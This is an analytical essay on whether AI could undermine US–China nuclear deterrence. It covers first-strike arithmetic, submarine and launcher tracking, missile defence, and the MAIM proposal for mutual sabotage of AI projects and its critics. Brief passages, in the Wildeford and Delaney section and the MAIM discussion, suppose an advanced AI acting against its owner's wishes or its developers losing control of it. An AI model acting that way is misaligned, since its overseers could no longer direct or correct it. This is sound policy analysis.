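Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700, of which more than 1,700 are deployed, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported by the newspaper The News.

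The difference in readiness is greater still. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had deployed at most 34 warheads in January. China stores the rest apart from their launchers, so its crews would need time to fit them to missiles before retaliating. Kristensen and colleagues think the crews would have that time, because a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension.

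China is also building launchers quickly. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles (343 silos and 132 trucks) and six submarines carrying 72 missiles. China started building 320 of the silos in 2020, and many may still be empty. Empty silos still help China, because an attacker who can't tell which ones are empty has to target them all. Aiming two warheads at every silo would take nearly 700, or about two-fifths of the warheads the United States now has deployed.

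No treaty limits any of this. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and China was never a party to it. Beijing and Washington held arms-control consultations in November 2023, and China notified the United States before a long-range missile test in September 2024, but neither step restricts what the two countries can build.

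Washington also wants a national missile shield, called Golden Dome. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but could not stop one the size of Russia's. SIPRI's estimates put China's arsenal between the two, much closer to North Korea's 60 or so warheads than to Russia's 4,400.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

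Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear submarines have collided because they were so hard to detect. AI might find them by combining many weak signals, such as faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also discusses satellites with lasers, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow each submarine once the satellites had found it.

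Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Underwater drones have little endurance and communicate poorly, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam them or play recordings of a submarine to draw the searchers away. He cites a study by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be much less reassuring if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, as in Pruet and colleagues' scenario.

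Geography makes Chinese submarines easier to track than American ones. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and partly because they had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. China's submarines, based on the island of Hainan, also have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open Pacific, while American submarines can sail straight into it. China can keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them, but an attacker then has a smaller area to search.

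Trucks that carry missiles hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data on them than analysts can examine, so AI would be useful for searching it. If AI narrowed each truck's location to a small enough area, an attacker could cover that area with nuclear explosions without knowing the truck's exact position.

However, the truck keeps moving while the missile flies. If it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could end up anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. A missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine might take 10 minutes, which would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometres. An attacker therefore needs fast missiles, or a way to redirect them in flight, as much as it needs good tracking.

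A state can take cheap measures to protect its mobile launchers. Lalwani suggested netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and the state could also drive its launchers faster. China has a better option because it can disperse its launchers among mountain tunnels across a vast area. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible, for this reason, for even a large nuclear power to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

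### Missile defence and command networks

A missile shield has less than 30 minutes to detect an attack, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. The attacker can add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would have to learn from data about the attacker's decoys, which the attacker has good reason to hide. An attacker that knew it was being watched could also alter its missile tests to mislead the algorithm.

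Command networks may be more vulnerable to AI, because AI is already improving quickly at hacking. A cyberattack might only need to delay the order to retaliate until missiles had destroyed the victim's weapons. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake a test for the start of a war. Any model it rehearsed on would only be as accurate as its knowledge of the network, which is one of the victim's best-kept secrets.

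Some nuclear powers have also planned for losing their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that would pass launch authority to lower commanders. China, by contrast, told other governments in April 2026 that its nuclear command was "highly centralized". Its crews launch on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, so an attacker would be tempted to target the links that carry it.

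### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰. The table shows that this chance falls quickly as *p* drops below 1. The last column repeats the calculation for 475 launchers, the number China has for intercontinental missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 475 survives |
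|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 62% |

An attacker who can destroy 95 percent of the launchers has almost no chance of escaping retaliation. Even if the attacker cuts the failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the attack is more likely to miss at least one launcher than to destroy them all.

The earlier example of two states dividing a prize gives a rough idea of how certain a leader would have to be that a disarming strike would work. Keeping half the prize for ever was worth 5, winning all of it was worth 10, and nuclear war meant a loss of 40. With those values, a strike is better than peace only if its chance of complete success exceeds 90 percent. A government that expected to lose everything by waiting would accept 80 percent, but against 100 launchers even that requires about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying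 each one.

Missile defence greatly increases an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation. Suppose that each surviving launcher fires one warhead and a shield stops 80 percent of them. If the attacker destroys 95 percent of the launchers, on average only one launcher in 100 gets a warhead through, and that chance rises from 0.6 to 37 percent. If the attacker destroys 99 percent of the launchers and the shield stops 90 percent of the remaining warheads, the chance is 90 percent. This is why Cold War strategists considered even an imperfect shield destabilising. The calculation assumes that decoys don't overwhelm the shield, but they might.

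These figures also assume that launchers fail independently of one another, which is unlikely. If every launcher relies on the same command network, one failure can stop them all from firing. Suppose that the attacker still destroys only 95 percent of launchers but also has a 20 percent chance of cutting the network permanently. The chance of no retaliation is then 20 percent plus 0.6 percent of the other 80 percent, or a little over 20 percent. Adding another 100 launchers to the same network would barely change that. A state can reduce this risk by building several separate networks or by letting commanders launch without an order, though the second option makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

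The attacker also has systems that could fail all at once. Suppose it would normally have a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys fool its tracking software completely and every launcher survives. Its chance of destroying them all falls only from 37 to 33 percent, but the average number of survivors rises from one to about 11. An attacker that relied on a single AI system would run this kind of risk and would have trouble estimating it.

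### Why Fearon expects deterrence to hold

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the power of nuclear weapons matters less than a state's ability to use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but no country can safely invade it. Before 1945, a state like that would have been helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it.

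By the same reasoning, an AI boom that multiplied America's economy would not let it conquer China. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI lead would therefore be of limited use to America in a dispute over China's survival or its government's hold on power. China would have less protection in smaller disputes, and Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize marginal territory.

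To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned at about the same time, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. AI could simulate the operation and estimate its chance of success, but no one would know whether to trust the estimate. Lalwani made the same point by imagining an official who tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on the basis of that claim.

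Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A first strike depends on sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one accurate picture of where everything is. Geist argues that this may be computationally intractable, so that even a superintelligent system could not solve it, and that the defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys. Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. A problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions, as delivery companies find when they plan routes. But an approximate solution is much less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine, and the defender can deliberately create the hardest cases.

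Geist also expects AI to help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", improving deception and so allowing deterrence to hold. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute gives examples, such as false images in a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Such deception would make a first strike riskier, but it could also lead both governments to spy more aggressively and build more weapons because neither could be sure of the balance of forces.

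If a rival developed a perfect missile shield, a country could still deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into well-guarded countries and could bring in small nuclear devices too. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, partly out of concern about American missile defences. These options strengthen Fearon's main conclusion, but they are not reassuring. If China hid bombs near American ports, it would have a second-strike capability, and the United States would face a terrifying crisis if it found one.

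### The case for worry

The boldest claim on the other side comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent before the enemy could use it. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and imagined huge numbers of tiny drones slipping into enemy territory to sabotage nuclear forces. Fearon replies to such claims that if AI can do anything physics allows, no policy could protect against it and no government could be trusted with it.

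The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press offer a more grounded reason for concern. They argued in 2006, long before the current AI boom, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they made the argument again 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In a 2017 article, which Pimpale summarises, they found that modern missiles are much more accurate than Cold War ones. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Pimpale thinks future missiles could cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, making leaders less reluctant to order one.

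Pimpale accepts that disarming a nuclear power has so far been impractical, but he thinks the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't win by building more interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender could win that way. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make tens of thousands of orbital interceptors affordable.

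The accounts of the two American rocket companies Pimpale cites suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration, which AI could mostly automate, account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If both became free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For costs to fall tenfold, production would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects this because engineering and testing also make up most of the price of bought-in parts.

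His argument also depends on a large AI gap that lasts for years. If China remained only months behind, its missiles would become cheaper at nearly the same time as American interceptors. China's strength in manufacturing would help it as well.

A rival would also see a large satellite network or missile shield long before it was ready, and could start building countermeasures. It would not get the same early warning of software that extracts more from data a state already collects. Winter-Levy warned that other states might not notice such a breakthrough, and that a fast enough advance could leave them vulnerable before they adapted. He believes that testing, doctrine and bureaucracy would slow the attacker too. The defender has an advantage because only a few of its weapons have to survive.

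### Why China has more to fear

An attack that destroyed 95 percent of each country's whole stockpile would leave the United States with about 185 warheads and China with about 31. One that destroyed 99 percent would leave 37 and six. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles, each carrying one warhead by current estimates, while an American submarine can carry far more warheads. China also has far fewer submarines and fewer warheads ready to fire. An American lead in AI would therefore threaten China's ability to retaliate long before an equal Chinese lead threatened America's.

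Whether six warheads are enough to deter is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough, because no gain would be worth losing several cities. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", the ability to destroy as many of an enemy's weapons as possible so that a war would be less devastating. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Damage limitation looks more achievable against China than against Russia because China's force is smaller. Even an imperfect first strike could worry Chinese leaders, since an American president who expected to lose fewer cities might take greater risks over Taiwan.

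This worry could also influence how China uses AI. Horowitz argues that states will be more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI, such as automated warning of attacks, if they are less confident that their second strike would survive. He thinks this helps explain why Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons while senior American officials are wary of AI in the core of their nuclear forces. By the same logic, an American AI lead could weaken China's nuclear forces but also make them more dangerous to the United States.

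Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at an early stage. China also does not fit the theory neatly. Its deterrent is less secure than that of the United States, yet in November 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that AI in nuclear command systems is assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and monitoring forces.

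China's main response so far has been to build more missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think it is building them partly to preserve its ability to retaliate after a first strike and partly to overcome missile defences, though prestige and the growth of other arsenals also matter. The Pentagon believes China also intends to be able to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land, but Kristensen and colleagues consider the evidence for a formal change of policy inconclusive. They add that Chinese leaders with a larger force might worry less about losing it and so be less likely to overreact. The build-up worsens the arms race, but it could make a crisis safer if it convinced Beijing that it did not have to fire its missiles early.

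## Whether mutual sabotage could replace the second strike

China's warheads may deter an American nuclear attack, but they do less to stop the United States from building far better AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explores this difference by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI (2025) in a single model. In the nuclear case, an attacker gains *V* if its first strike disarms the rival, which happens with probability *π*, and suffers a loss of *D* if the strike fails. The attempt costs *I* either way. Striking is better than waiting only if

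*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose nuclear war means a loss of 40, as in the earlier examples, and attempting a strike means a loss of 1. A strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if winning is worth more than about 5.6. That threshold rises to 42 if the chance is 50%, and to 370 if it is 10%. A secure second strike makes success so unlikely that no realistic prize justifies an attack. Waiting is then safe, because the rival faces the same calculation.

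Waiting is not safe in the model's AGI race, because the first country to reach AGI dominates the other, which cannot hit back. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers as well. The model assumes this domination, though a real loser would probably still have nuclear weapons. But a government that shares the assumption will look for a way to stop its rival before it reaches AGI.

### The proposal

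In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a substitute for the missing second strike. Under MAIM, each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival because its makers might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They expect a state that understands this to disable the project before it is finished, so a rival that expects sabotage will not make the bid.

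Delaney divides the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader: China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, China is willing to sabotage American projects to prevent that, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold. Together these give a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how three claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all hold.

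The threatened responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The milder responses give the rival a chance to stop before anyone resorts to the more severe ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default, because governments already spy on one another and large data centres are hard to protect. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, put data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage. Later, states could add inspections and shared off-switches. The standoff is meant to last for years, until governments agree on something better.

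### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt compare MAIM to how the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction. But MAIM and mutual assured destruction work quite differently.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Mutual sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | Destruction of the rival's cities | Delay or loss of the rival's most advanced AI project |
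| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether the victim can still respond | Yes, with the weapons that survive | Yes after sabotage, but perhaps not after a rival achieves dominance |
| Whether the threat is sure to work | Almost certain to cause terrible damage | Uncertain, because the rival may repair or move the project |

A state can wait until it is sure that a nuclear attack has happened, because it can still punish the attacker afterwards. But if it waits until its rival has dominant AI, it may have lost its chance to act. Sabotage therefore has to happen before that point, and the state that suffers it still has all its nuclear weapons and a strong motive to respond.

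Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Both governments sometimes tried to escape this constraint by building weapons suited to a first strike and planning to fight a nuclear war, but their leaders always came back to the view that a large attack would be futile. MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first, based on disputed evidence about what the other is building. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

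Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a nuclear attack is visible, easy to attribute and impossible to mistake for ordinary activity, while sabotage may look like an accident or someone else's work. They also point out that nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, but an advanced AI might act against its owner's wishes. Leaving a rival's weapons alone until it uses them may therefore be safer with missiles than with AI.

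Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They describe it as a form of preemption, more like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme than nuclear retaliation. They argue that the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible, since a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to invest in a project that may fail. They add that MAIM needs to work for only a few years.

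This is a fair answer to the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also implies that Mazarr's main point is right, because an arrangement that depends on preemption cannot have much crisis stability. The Iranian example is also less encouraging than it seems, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anonymous sabotage may discourage a project, but it is a bad way to escalate step by step, because American officials could not tell from an unexplained fault in a data centre which activity China wanted them to stop.

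Hendrycks and Khoja make a better argument, that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would give those temptations some order. They are probably right about covert sabotage, since cyber commands will prepare for it whatever the official doctrine is. Their argument is less convincing for missile strikes. Most of the evidence suggests that neither government would readily start a war over AI, so a public doctrine that included missile strikes as an escalation option could make such strikes more likely.

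### Threatening a nuclear power

Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their doubt seems more justified for China, which has few ways to deliver conventional weapons to the American mainland, than for the United States, which has long-range bombers. But either attacker would have to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

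The earlier example of two states dividing a prize gives a rough idea of how much risk a desperate government would accept. Keeping half the prize forever was worth 5, and nuclear war meant a loss of 40. A state certain to lose its half by waiting would accept up to a one-in-eight chance of nuclear war if an attack were sure to stop its rival, and up to one in sixteen if the attack had only an even chance of working. The threat is therefore less credible on the higher steps of the ladder, where the risk of war is greater.

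Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker would not need to escalate far. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also expect opinion to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

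Opinion may not change quickly enough. The idea of mutual assured destruction took hold only after years with nuclear weapons, and a rapid AI takeoff would give governments much less time. At present, as Wildeford and Delaney say, nearly everyone regards training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. China would also need to sabotage Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about the same time, or the lead would pass to whichever it missed. The United States would face many Chinese developers, some of which rent data centres in countries not involved in the conflict.

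*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also makes it a condition of stability that each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough capacity to sabotage them. It notes that governments could increase both. But a trailing state's capacity may shrink as it falls behind. In the British and American hacking test of 2026, China's Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as American models on tasks that required working attacks. The test did not measure the skill of China's own hackers, who may be much better than that gap suggests. Still, a cyberattack may stop working when the enemy's defences improve, whereas a submarine's missiles remain as destructive even if the enemy's economy doubles.

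*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how covert sabotage could stop working. An advanced project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own weaknesses, and better surveillance could keep saboteurs away from its buildings. Governments would then lose their least dangerous options just as AI became most alarming, and only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

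Mazarr adds that a MAIM threat might lead a state to develop AI faster, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could block the attack altogether. The threat would then damage arms-race stability as well as crisis stability.

### Delay and defeat

Sabotage may also be too weak to stop a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that developers watch training runs so closely that they would probably notice interference, and could restart from a saved copy. He reports that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but never stopped either,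 though he admits the sample is small.

If sabotage is unreliable, a bold government may take the risk. Suppose the prize is worth 10, success would raise the leader's share from half to all of it, and the project costs 1. If sabotage would cost the leader only the project, the bid is worth making unless the chance of being stopped exceeds 80 percent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued similarly, without the numbers, that a government that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try.

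Adding punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage. If a failed bid also brought retaliation that lowered the leader's payoff by 2, a 57 percent chance of being stopped would deter it. Abecassis expects MAIM to need punishment of this kind, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists generally consider deterrence by punishment more dangerous than deterrence by denial, which only makes an action likely to fail.

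Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. They argue that tying the heaviest threats to AI that designs its own successors could steer the rival towards slower and safer methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it strengthened its defences and refused to negotiate, it would reveal hostile intentions. This inference is shaky, because a company that fears theft by criminals or a foreign state also has reason to protect its data centres.

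A delay could still matter a great deal. If the rival is six months behind, delaying the leader by six months closes the gap, and a country that was about to be overwhelmed becomes an equal. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model counts as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. But the leader could sabotage its rival too. If both lost half their speed, a seven-point gap on Epoch's index would stay the same, and both would have gained time without changing the balance.

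The time gained by sabotage might be worth having, but it would run out. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage can slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips reduce the number of large data centres a project needs. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3 suggested that the computing needed for a given level of ability fell to about a sixth in roughly two years. If that continued, a project that needed 36 data centres today would need six in two years and one in four. Finding a single building among thousands is much harder than finding 36. This doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, who seek only a delay of some years, but governments would have to use those years to agree on something else.

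### Moving the line back

Deterrence requires a line that the rival can't avoid crossing and that others can see and understand. The deterring state must be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. The rival must also be weighing that harm against the gain. MIRI finds that MAIM's weakest point is its choice of line, automated research, which comes so late that there would be little time to respond. Abecassis therefore proposes deterring earlier.

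MAIM's backers partly answer by proposing that a state use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified but can get them only by threatening sabotage first. It could threaten something else, such as targets outside AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the state might not trust information obtained that way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is harder to watch than MAIM assumes.

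Abecassis would therefore draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because factories and large buildings are much easier to see than a model's abilities. A line that early would hold back advanced AI in general, including uses that nobody fears, and he accepts that tradeoff.

Drawing the line early, at data centres or chip-making, would make the threat of sabotage easier to enforce but harder to believe. Both countries already build large data centres, and companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in them, so each government would be threatening to attack the other for something it was doing itself. Many chip factories are in Taiwan, where a threat against them would become part of a dispute that could already lead to war. An early line could work as part of an agreement in which both sides gave up the same things.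 Abecassis suggests combining threats with promises to share the benefits of AI.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr would rather make attacks pointless. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts.

The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington could make this official doctrine and be open about its forces, and the two countries could work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the governments trust each other so little, but he thinks later measures could build on them.

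Washington would also invest heavily in intelligence on AI programmes in China and elsewhere. Mazarr expects information about AI progress to become more important than reports on the other side's armed forces. In his account, this intelligence effort would include the ability to trace attacks and notice early signs that someone has lost control of an AI system.

The United States would keep developing and using AI so that it never fell decisively behind, since fear of that could push it into desperate measures.

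The most important part is resilience. American companies and the government would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure, build spare capacity, and strengthen power grids, computer networks and disaster services. A country that could keep functioning through an attack and retaliate by many different means would have something close to a second strike. Frelinger and Mueller propose a related strategy, AGI Rideout, which adds new defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI helps it build.

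All this would make sabotage less tempting and a crisis much safer. In the example of the divided prize, suppose that protection cuts the chance that an attack stops a rival's project from 50 percent to 10 percent. A state that expected to lose everything by waiting would then accept at most a one-in-80 chance of nuclear war to attack the project, down from one in 16.

But the same change makes a bid for dominance more attractive. Suppose a leader gives up 1 to make the bid and gains 5 if it succeeds. The expected net gain is 1.5 if the chance of being stopped is 50 percent, and 3.5 if it is 10 percent. Resilient Equilibrium guarantees retaliation for an attack on data centres, but not for building superintelligence first without attacking anyone. It also offers no outside check on a developer who is losing control of a system, since a well-protected project is harder for foreigners to shut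 down.

Mazarr argues that no such runaway leader will appear, because superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes this less certain than it was when he wrote in early 2026. The advice to stay level is also easier for the United States to follow than for China, because American controls on chips and computing power are designed to stop China from keeping up. Beijing would therefore see a hardened rival pulling ahead.

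China would then have to rely on its nuclear weapons or on promises the United States may not keep once it has a decisive lead. If Fearon is right that AI can't undermine nuclear retaliation, China's weapons would be enough, and MAIM would add a risk of war for little benefit. If he is wrong, Resilient Equilibrium would leave China with no remedy. MAIM would offer one, but at great risk, because China would have to act while American nuclear forces were intact and its own were coming under threat.

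The most dangerous period may be while the two countries are hardening their data centres. This takes years, and a government that expects to lose its chance to sabotage the other's data centres has a reason to act before then. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. The two countries would do better to harden at the same pace and explain what they were doing, but this would require much of the trust they lack.

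Delaney shows that the two approaches call for conflicting security policies. Someone who prefers MAIM should want remote data centres with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and disable them without missiles. Someone who prefers an American race to superintelligence should want hardened sites, training spread over many locations and a firm commitment to retaliate. Weak security would also let criminals and other states steal models as easily as China could sabotage them, which is hard to reconcile with the effort in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Developers could guard the model files closely while leaving the buildings exposed, but a hacker who can corrupt a training run can often copy the model too.

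Delaney recommends research on verification whichever approach a government prefers, because it would make a later agreement possible. Research on keeping AI under control would also help by shortening any pause governments needed.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version of resilience, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its projects and hide how advanced they were. They think this would be risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM, and that it would keep a decisive American victory possible. Mazarr wants openness and mutual restraint, but his plan also involves concealing and dispersing data centres, so the early stages of the two policies would look much the same to Beijing.

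## How AI would affect a US–China crisis

The main danger in a crisis is preemption, whereas sabotage and preventive attack are responses to what a rival's AI may do in a few years.

In a reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He illustrated it with a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns and would be glad if the burglar left, but either may shoot for fear that the other will.

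### When a state should strike first

Suppose a state loses *L*₁ if it strikes first, whether or not its rival was planning to attack. If it waits, it loses *L*₂ if the rival strikes and nothing if the rival doesn't. When the chance of an attack is *p*, waiting costs *p* × *L*₂ on average, so striking first is better if

*p* > *L*₁/*L*₂.

If a state would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, it should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 95 percent. If the losses are 20 and 80, it should strike once that chance passes 25 percent. The first case resembles a standoff between two nuclear powers that can both retaliate. The second might describe a fight over satellites or military networks, in which whoever attacks first can blind the other side.

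AI could change how much a state would lose by striking first or by being struck. The table starts with hypothetical losses of 60 for striking first and 80 for being struck.

| Change | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Strike if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| AI finds more of the rival's missile launchers | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| The rival uses AI to run better decoys | 72 | 80 | 90% |
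| The state's own forces come to depend on one network | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The state builds spare networks | 60 | 75 | 80% |

Schelling asked whether mutual fear could grow, with each side's suspicion adding to the other's until one attacked. He found that it doesn't build up gradually between two calculating players who know each other's situation. Both attack if either has enough reason to, and otherwise both wait.

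Suppose Washington would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, while Beijing would lose 20 and 80. If Beijing puts the chance of an American attack at 10 percent, both wait. If an alarm raises its estimate to 30 percent, Beijing should strike. If Washington can follow that reasoning, it expects an attack with near certainty, which is enough to exceed even its own high threshold for striking first. A secure America is therefore safer if China is secure too. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

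He added that people who act from nervousness instead of calculation are different, because one person's fear can increase the other's. Leaders in a real crisis probably act from somewhere between nervousness and calculation.

### Automated warnings

AI could also change a government's estimate of the chance of attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

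In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to learn from. A rival or a third party might also feed it false signals.

Even a very accurate warning system can raise alarms that are probably false. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If officials thought the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 before the alarm, they should put it at about 9 percent afterwards. If they started at one in 100, they should put it at 50 percent, and if they started at one in ten, at about 92 percent. A state that strikes only if it is at least 95 percent sure of an attack would wait in all three cases, while a state that needs to be only 25 percent sure would strike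 in the last two.

Cutting false alarms to a tenth also makes each alarm more convincing. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 1 percent before an alarm would then have reason to put it at 91 percent afterward. Fewer false alarms are still an improvement, but an officer who doubted a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, would have a harder time explaining why.

Someone relying on an AI system in a crisis might not doubt it at all, because people tend to trust automated systems too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

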